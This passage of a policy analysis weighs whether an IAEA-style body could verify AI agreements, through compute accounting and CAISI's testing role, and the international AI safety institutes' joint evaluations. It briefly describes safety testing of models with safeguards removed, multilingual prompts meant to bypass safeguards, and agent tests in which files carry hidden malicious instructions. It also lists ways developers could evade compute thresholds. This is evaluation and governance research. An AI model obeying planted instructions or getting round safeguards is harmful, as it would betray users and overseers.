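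Safeguards did alert the IAEA's Board to a problem. The Board knew which stockpile the inspectors could no longer see, and Iran's refusal to let them in was also a warning. But the IAEA could not make Iran readmit them. An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have even less power over the United States or China, since either could veto action against itself.

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

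Even with full access, inspectors cannot measure everything exactly. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel, with a measurement error of 1%. The year's accounts are then uncertain by 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so ten bombs' worth of plutonium could be missing without inspectors being able to tell the loss from measurement error.

Inspectors look for what they call material unaccounted for:

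opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, a loss must be about 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 260 kg, for inspectors to catch it 95% of the time with false alarms only 5% of the time. That is enough material for about 33 bombs.

Balancing the books every month helps, because the plant handles only 667 kg in each period and the uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg, less than one bomb's worth. But over a year, the monthly errors add up to 80 kg if the same badly calibrated instrument causes them each time, or about 23 kg if they vary at random and partly cancel out. Both totals exceed one bomb's worth, so the accounts alone can't show whether that much material is missing. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and a close study of how the plant works.

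The AI counterpart would be an account of computing power. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an agreement requires countries to declare any training run of 10^26 operations or more. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That equals about 69 million chip-hours, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the doubling time for the computation behind frontier models at about six months, so an agreement aimed only at the largest runs might need a higher threshold. A run of 10^27 operations would take about 320,000 of the same chips over the same period.

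Chips are much easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas plutonium can get stuck in a plant's pipes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Each data centre would also keep a record of how its chips were used. The operator would then try to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

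Inspectors face uncertainty again when they try to establish how the chips were used. If they cannot account for 1% of the working time of 100,000 chips in a data centre over 90 days, the gap is about 3 × 10^24 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals with training limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The gap is only 3% of the illustrative run, but it is three times the strictest of these limits.

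A false claim about efficiency could hide more. If the operator reported using 35% of the chips' capacity when the true figure was 40%, it could hide about 4 × 10^25 operations, or two-fifths of the run. Inspectors would therefore need to know how efficiently a given job should run, as well as how many chips were in the building.

| | Plutonium plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Kilograms, by weighing and sampling | Chips, by counting and serial number |
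| Use over time | Material entering and leaving | Chip-hours, electricity and data traffic |
| Checks between visits | Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras, perhaps sensors on the chips |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg | A number of operations, which falls as algorithms improve |
| Hardest thing to establish | Whether a small loss is real | What the chips were computing |

### The case against an IAEA for AI

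Two papers from 2023 did much to start the academic debate. Ho and colleagues described four institutions, one of which would set international standards for advanced AI and might monitor compliance. Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A government would have to show that it enforced agreed standards at home, and other countries could refuse to trade AI products or chips with countries that failed. Belfield considers this the closest substantive proposal to an IAEA for AI, although Trager and colleagues took their models from aviation, shipping and finance. Certifying countries would expose fewer company secrets, but it would mean trusting each government to inspect its own national champions.

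Some critics think the nuclear comparison fails because a model, unlike plutonium, is a file that anyone with access can copy and run elsewhere. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds nothing in AI capabilities equivalent to nuclear material. An AI agency might therefore adopt the IAEA's structure without the measurements that IAEA inspectors rely on.

The usual answer is to track the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. With so few suppliers, inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace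 much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is still enough for about 30 of the illustrative training runs at once. Tracking hardware also does little about a stolen or published model, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) raises a related doubt, that outsiders can see little of what happens inside data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, however, that satellites reliably find the buildings themselves if they draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class. They rely on a single study, in which a computer program found every site above that size but missed all four smaller sites in its sample. The illustrative run would draw about 32 megawatts, so satellites should detect it. If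 its operators spread it over a year, they would need only about 8,000 chips and 8 megawatts, and satellites might miss the site. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. If a government is actively hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

Better algorithms make all of this harder because they reduce the computation needed for a given AI capability each year, while the 8 kg figure for plutonium stays the same. If developers could get the same result from 10^25 operations, they would need about 3,200 chips for 90 days. Ansari describes other ways around a threshold. A developer can train a large model, keep it private and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. Developers can also spread training over many sites, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion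 parameters across continents. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more places that are harder to find. I see no good answer to this in the verification research, which mostly treats chip tracking as effective for a limited time.

Civilian and military uses also overlap more in AI. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring its enrichment, but one customer may use an AI model to repair software while another uses the same model to attack it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors first establish which models, data and code a developer used, and then test those for dangerous abilities. This would only be as useful as the tests, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

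Commercial secrecy is a problem for nuclear plants too, and the IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. A frontier model is more vulnerable, because a thief who copies the file gets most of what the developer paid for. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to check a data centre without reading its data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving the centre. The operator would keep the data and would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints.

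Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start on these fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

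Ansari reaches a similar conclusion after rating 20 mechanisms. Physical inspection and rough monitoring of electricity use are ready now. Meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology. So governments that wanted verification soon would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, while the methods that best protect secrets would not be ready until years later.

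Political agreement may be harder to get than the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts the present disagreement about AI's dangers with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could change governments' minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. That is plausible, but governments would then need methods that researchers had already built and tested.

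### Which functions could transfer

An AI agency could most easily copy the IAEA's work on safety standards and technical information exchange. Governments could agree on test methods and accident reports without opening their data centres to inspectors, and each could decide how much to adopt. The agency could also use the IAEA's voting rules if the United States accepted a body it did not control.

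Accounting for chips in large, declared data centres is a realistic next step. Inspectors could begin with counts, cameras and electricity records. They could also adopt the IAEA's practice of special inspections, which go beyond routine ones when something looks wrong. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests triggers for these, such as computing patterns that do not match the declared work, credible reports from third parties and failures to report to the agency. This would all require a treaty or similar agreement that told inspectors what to look for.

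Checking what the chips have computed is further off, and nobody can yet guarantee finding every hidden site. An AI agency might have to accept a lower standard of proof than the IAEA aims for and partly compensate with regular contact between experts and voluntary openness, as governments have done in parts of nuclear arms control.

The IAEA's enforcement would transfer badly to AI, because its strongest step is to refer a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Offering technology in return for inspections, as the IAEA does, might work for countries that need American chips or models. China would be a harder case. Both it and the United States would have to accept far broader inspections than they allow at their nuclear plants.

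## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the core

Lehane suggested building the global body outward from CAISI, which OpenAI also wants to become the main federal tester of AI. CAISI has tested frontier models for two years and has access to them through agreements with five developers. It is small, no statute establishes it, and it works to help American companies beat foreign ones. In June 2026, President Trump set up a new system for early government access to AI models and put other agencies in charge of it.

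### From safety institute to standards center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That October, Lehane asked the White House to have CAISI resist international regulations, which was already part of its instructions.

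The commerce secretary established CAISI. Congress funds it each year through NIST's budget, but in June 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress to make it permanent and define its powers. Without such a law, CAISI depends on companies' consent. Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration had no authority to make developers submit models for vetting, though it could use CAISI for a voluntary system.

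CAISI's budget is tiny for the job OpenAI has in mind. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts its share of the 2026 budget at $10 million, while Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $11 million. The administration has asked for much more in 2027: $28 million according to Gates and Szakal, or $27 million according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The higher figure seems to include about $1 million of general adjustments that the lower one omits. The request would also pay for 34 new posts in NIST's AI work. Even with the increase, CAISI would have far less than the €172 million that the IAEA proposed to spend on safeguards in 2026.

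The increase is notable because the administration wanted to cut NIST's total budget by more than half. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Congress was still working on the 2027 budget in the summer.

CAISI has also lost two directors in quick succession. Collin Burns resigned, reportedly after being asked to. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, took over in April 2026 and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* identified NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as the acting replacement. Foreign institutes would find it hard to plan multi-year joint work with an office whose leadership changes every few months.

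### How CAISI tests a model

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of companies to five. Meta and Nvidia, which also develop advanced models, were not among them.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how developers give CAISI access to their models before launch, often in versions with weakened or no safeguards. A normal chatbot may refuse to help write an attack program, so testers learn little about what a thief or a clever user could get out of it. With the safeguards off, they can measure what the model can do.

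CAISI's staff then test the model for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The developer may voluntarily make improvements based on CAISI's work. The developer decides whether to release the model, and CAISI can examine it again afterwards.

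By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's announcement does not describe the individual tests or specify what result would be cause for alarm. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency about testing. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing how often CAISI has found a serious problem or what the developer did about it.

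### CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek

CAISI publishes more about Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) concluded that the model performed roughly as well as the best American models had about eight months earlier.

CAISI compared the most capable publicly released American and Chinese models on benchmarks in five domains and combined the results into one score for each model. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task:

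odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 3^(lead ÷ 200)

If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points ahead has odds of 3 to 1 and solves the task 75% of the time, while a model 400 points ahead has odds of 9 to 1 and solves it 90% of the time. The same lead makes less difference on easy tasks. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time would rise only to about 96% with another 200 points.

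The eight-month figure depends on the choice of benchmarks, and a different set could give a longer or shorter lag. It also leaves out unreleased models. American labs keep stronger models in-house, so the lag behind their best work may be longer. The score measures only ability, which is one part of the risk. An open-weight model can be weaker than its American rivals and still be more dangerous, because users can strip out its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

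An earlier NIST report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, went further. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and it treated their censorship as a possible risk to US national security. Security flaws matter to users in any country, but adoption measures commercial success, which an international safety inspector would have no reason to assess.

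In CAISI's budget request, NIST asks for extra money partly to promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and the listed tasks include analysing Chinese models and their vulnerabilities. This doesn't prove that CAISI's measurements of DeepSeek are wrong, but it means China would be joining a body whose central office is tasked with helping China's competitors.

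Chinese developers would also have good reason to refuse the kind of access that American companies give. They would be handing an unreleased model, perhaps without its safeguards, to a US office that works with American security agencies. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 without anyone's permission because the weights were public. If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, CAISI would lose that access to the models it most needs to test.

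Each country could test its own models by agreed methods and share the results, so that China would not have to submit models to CAISI. The United States would then have to take Chinese results largely on trust. Alternatively, a neutral staff could do the testing, as IAEA staff do inspections. CAISI could help design those tests, but it would no longer be the core of the body.

### Executive Order 14409

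Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day before OpenAI released its blueprint. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model. The LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* welcomed the cut to 30 days, arguing that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

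The official text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts three bodies in charge of the system for new models: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult several officials, including NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

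A developer first asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies use a classified benchmark to measure the model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides whether it is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

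All of this is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises a licensing requirement. The system is also narrower than CAISI's own work, because it covers models based only on their cyber abilities. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it.

In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe NIST as "relegated to a consultative role". They note that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models, and they could not tell whether the new system would connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the dangers, and noted that the order relies on existing budgets.

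One argument for putting the NSA in charge is that it knows far more about offensive hacking than a measurement agency does, and Anthropic's Mythos had made hacking the urgent problem. But an intelligence agency's secret threshold would be even harder to share abroad than CAISI's classified tests.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It did not release the document, disclose the tests or say when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

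The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. That question bears directly on OpenAI's global plan, because if the framework does prevent sharing, CAISI's partners abroad might have to wait for the US government's permission or go without the models.

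There is also now doubt about how voluntary the system is. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law, public rules or a right of appeal.

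The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, and Conner's two articles are one critic's view, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion in July, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". OpenAI agreed to the request over GPT-5.6, and nobody has shown that the government threatened it. But the company had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen a competitor lose two products.

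The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory review the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and, unlike many private assessors, don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would publish the criteria for trusted partners, giving it a larger role but still not the central one.

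OpenAI had wanted a different result. In its summer 2026 newsletter *Keeping America out in front on AI*, the company says it pushed for CAISI to play a central role in deciding which models to review, by what criteria and how quickly. After GPT-5.6, it had practical reasons to want this, because it could plan a launch around published criteria and a deadline but not around a White House request that could come at any time.

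### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI a permanent institution whose director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI could hire quickly at competitive salaries, borrow experts and data from other agencies, and use classified computers.

OpenAI's proposed mandatory tests would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

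There is a good argument for the deadline, since an office that can delay a launch indefinitely effectively has a veto. But the deadline also makes the system's strength depend on CAISI's budget. If Congress kept that budget at around $11 million while companies released models increasingly often, the deadline could regularly pass before CAISI finished the "mandatory" evaluation. An extension for models that had already shown worrying results would reduce that risk, but the blueprint does not include one.

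CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine the largest developers periodically. The assessors would review security, companies' internal use of powerful models and, above all, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors. The public would otherwise know little about this, because a company can use a model for research long before releasing it.

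Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, report serious safety incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and shield whistleblowers from retaliation. Companies would face penalties for breaking the rules and would not get blanket protection from liability for severe harm.

In exchange, federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) gives California, New York and Illinois as models. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety plans, New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent checks. If enough large states copied these laws, companies would in effect face one national standard.

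Lehane wrote in the July essay that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts with classified access could do better. This division of labour is sound if CAISI can do the work, but until it can, no one would do the most demanding reviews.

### Whose interests does it serve?

Much of the press commentary on the blueprint was about why OpenAI had written it, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology. Suspicion of OpenAI's motives is understandable, because it would be one of the first companies under the new regime and was proposing who would test its models, what the tester could do and which other laws would no longer apply. CAISI already tests OpenAI's models, so the main new benefit for the company would be a single national rule that no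 state could tighten.

The critique is more about the order in which things would happen. Many of the blueprint's duties rely on methods that do not exist yet, such as reliable measures of self-improvement and a profession of certified assessors. Congress could override state laws in a single vote, but building those methods would take years. If the override came first, companies could escape the existing rules long before the replacements worked. The blueprint says that the override should come with a "comprehensive federal framework in place", but it does not make clear whether that means an enacted law or a CAISI able to enforce it.

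OpenAI responds that democratic governments should make the important decisions about AI, and that companies should not govern their own most powerful models. In the July essay, Lehane argued that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to enforce and would divert money from safety, especially at start-ups. The blueprint also limits its heaviest duties to the largest developers, which weakens the charge that OpenAI wants to burden smaller competitors.

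These are reasonable arguments for a national law, but they do not explain why CAISI should lack the power to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's interest and the public's are most likely to differ on this point. The company's best defence is probably that an official could abuse such a power. The events of June strengthened that argument, although Conner concludes from them that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

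OpenAI's record on particular bills partly supports both sides. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or joined a similar framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Under this proposal, a private, voluntary agreement could have replaced a public legal duty.

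By June 2026 the company favored considerably stricter regulation. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, along with compulsory CAISI evaluations. The blueprint treats the state laws as a minimum on which Congress should build. In July Lehane said that many provisions of a draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were worthy of support.

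The change may reflect real worry about more capable models, which is the reason OpenAI gives. OpenAI may also have changed its position because large states had started to regulate and it could no longer expect to avoid binding rules. It has always wanted one national standard instead of many state ones, but it became willing to accept a tougher one.

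## Linking the world's AI safety institutes

Governments had already been connecting CAISI with AI safety institutes abroad for eighteen months when Lehane suggested it. Their network has ten members, including the United States but not China. The members have run three joint tests, which are the best evidence on whether separate national offices can produce findings they all accept. They have produced such findings for a simple benchmark, but they have no common way of interpreting results. A global body would need one before it could act on any results.

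### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists the founders as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute became the network's first chair. The programme included scientists from governments outside the network, so a country could join technical discussions without being a member.

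The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) commits its founders to very little. It describes a forum for technical experts, with four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting tests, and helping more countries take part. The plans for all four include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and no institute has to share its results with another.

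In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government described this as a new focus on the science of evaluation and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The membership stayed the same.

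The United States hosted the San Diego meeting and remains active. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The federal government now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026), and CAISI has changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

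The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good testing practice. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the guidance draws most heavily on a NIST document. The United States can therefore shape the network's methods without chairing it. But if Lehane wanted formal American leadership, Washington would have to take the coordinating role back from Britain or start something new.

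### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used easy public benchmarks because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their scores on school maths problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

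| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first maths score was more than six points below the American one, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the model's answers and how much room they gave it to reason. Correcting Singapore's test lowered the model's error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the apparent mistakes came from the test itself.

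The reading scores differed for another reason. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The American team had spent extra time tuning its instructions, and its score was more than nine points higher than the British team's. Neither team made a mistake. The American score is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user who tries hard, while the British score is closer to what it does for someone who makes less effort. If the law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, Llama would have needed them based on the American score but not the British one.

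*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which nine of the ten members, all except the United States, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

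Human graders found an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, with most languages slightly behind English. The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers. It disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the languages. Most often, they disagreed when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute that relied on such a grader could mistake differences in how well it grades each language for differences in the tested model's safety.

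Laws also differ between countries. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Two institutes could therefore agree on what an answer means and still have good reason to grade it differently.

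The same nine members then tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on two strands of this testing in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the first, which tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were explicit requests for help with fraud or with obtaining private data. Others were innocent requests that could cause the agent to leak private information or that led it to a file with hidden malicious instructions.

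The agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. With 156 tasks, chance can move a 46% pass rate by about 8 points in either direction, which could explain many of the gaps between languages. The AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

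An agent could also pass a safety test because it is unable to carry out the harmful instructions. The Canadian team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they often failed to operate the tools that the instructions required. A safety agency that only counted passes would have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi, but the team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

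UK AISI led the second strand, on hacking. It ran the tests with the European Union's AI Office and Australia, partly using code that CAISI had written. The testers changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. Most changes made little difference, including doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process. Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. On the easier of two sets of tasks, a search of the logs found signs of such faults in 40% of one agent's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such faults are dangerous in a safety test because they make a model seem less capable of hacking than it is.

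The United States, home to the leading AI companies, had helped run the pilot but was not among the participants in either of the two later exercises, the network's largest tests. It had not left the network, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at a members' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

### What the members agreed on

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that the members completed in July 2026, addresses the problem from the reading test. It recommends that testers always use the same scoring rules and graders. When testers want to measure the most each model can do, they may use different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. The guidance also recommends that they record each change to the prompts and its effect on the results.

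That is sensible, but scores will still depend on how hard each tester tries. A government that wanted a reassuring result could test its own companies' models with mediocre prompts and report the scores accurately. Other governments could detect this only by reading the logs or repeating the test.

The guidance is also narrow, covering only automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It is for independent evaluators, who may work for businesses as well as governments. The members left out agents, attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. They also left out the interpretation of results, a priority in their 2024 mission statement. An international safety agreement would depend heavily on all of these. UK AISI expects the members to work on agents next.

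### Four degrees of linking

Lehane did not specify how closely he wanted to connect the institutes. The connection could range from exchanging methods to setting up a common authority. Governments would have to give up more control as the connection became closer.

| Degree of linking | Law | Security clearance | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Existing mandates are enough | None for published methods | None |
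| Testing jointly | Agreements on sharing data and results | None for ordinary tests; needed for tests that use secret material | Public models, or the developer's consent |
| Accepting each other's results | Rules on which foreign tests count and for what purpose | Enough for partners to check sensitive tests | Access for the first tester, and for others when they repeat a test |
| A common secretariat with a mandate | A treaty or similar agreement, with a budget and voting rules | Cleared international staff, or unclassified tests only | A right of access under each member's law |

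The network's members regularly exchange methods and have tested models together three times. Six of the seven main models tested had public weights, so the institutes could run them without the developers' help. A joint test of an unreleased model would be harder to arrange, because the developer would have to trust every institute taking part.

CAISI and UK AISI have come fairly close to this kind of cooperation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with both institutes, and credits their work on dangerous capabilities and biological misuse with concrete improvements to the company's systems. But these partnerships involve only one company and two closely allied countries. Extending them to all ten members would require many more agreements and create many more places from which a model could leak.

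Secrecy limits joint testing even between friendly countries. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, members left open the question of what evaluators should share. Canada's institute later proposed that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons and effective ways around a model's safeguards. This is a good rule for preventing misuse, but partners would see less of the most important tests than of any others.

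If national institutes accepted each other's results, a developer would not have to go through much the same test in ten places. OpenAI favours a network of these institutes that can "recognize trusted evidence". The difficulty is partly legal. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A European regulator could use CAISI's data, but it could not adopt an American verdict, because CAISI does not approve or block releases.

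Britain coordinates meetings and documents, but it cannot order a test, demand access to a model or settle a dispute between members. Governments would have to agree to give a secretariat those powers, and each would probably need a law giving it access to its own companies' models. Linking the institutes could prepare the technical staff for such a body, but it would not give them the authority that Lehane's comparison with the IAEA implies.

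### China outside the network

China has no institution in the network. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association began as a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes, rather than a single government testing office like CAISI or UK AISI. Its initial members included Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose conference Altman addressed in 2023. The association can represent Chinese experts internationally, but a foreign institute planning a joint test would first have to find out which members could run one.

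One candidate is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. According to Tanner and colleagues, it launched an initiative in Geneva in July 2026 that called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity to evaluate models. China therefore now has its own initiative to link testers, in addition to WAICO, the intergovernmental organisation it is setting up in Shanghai.

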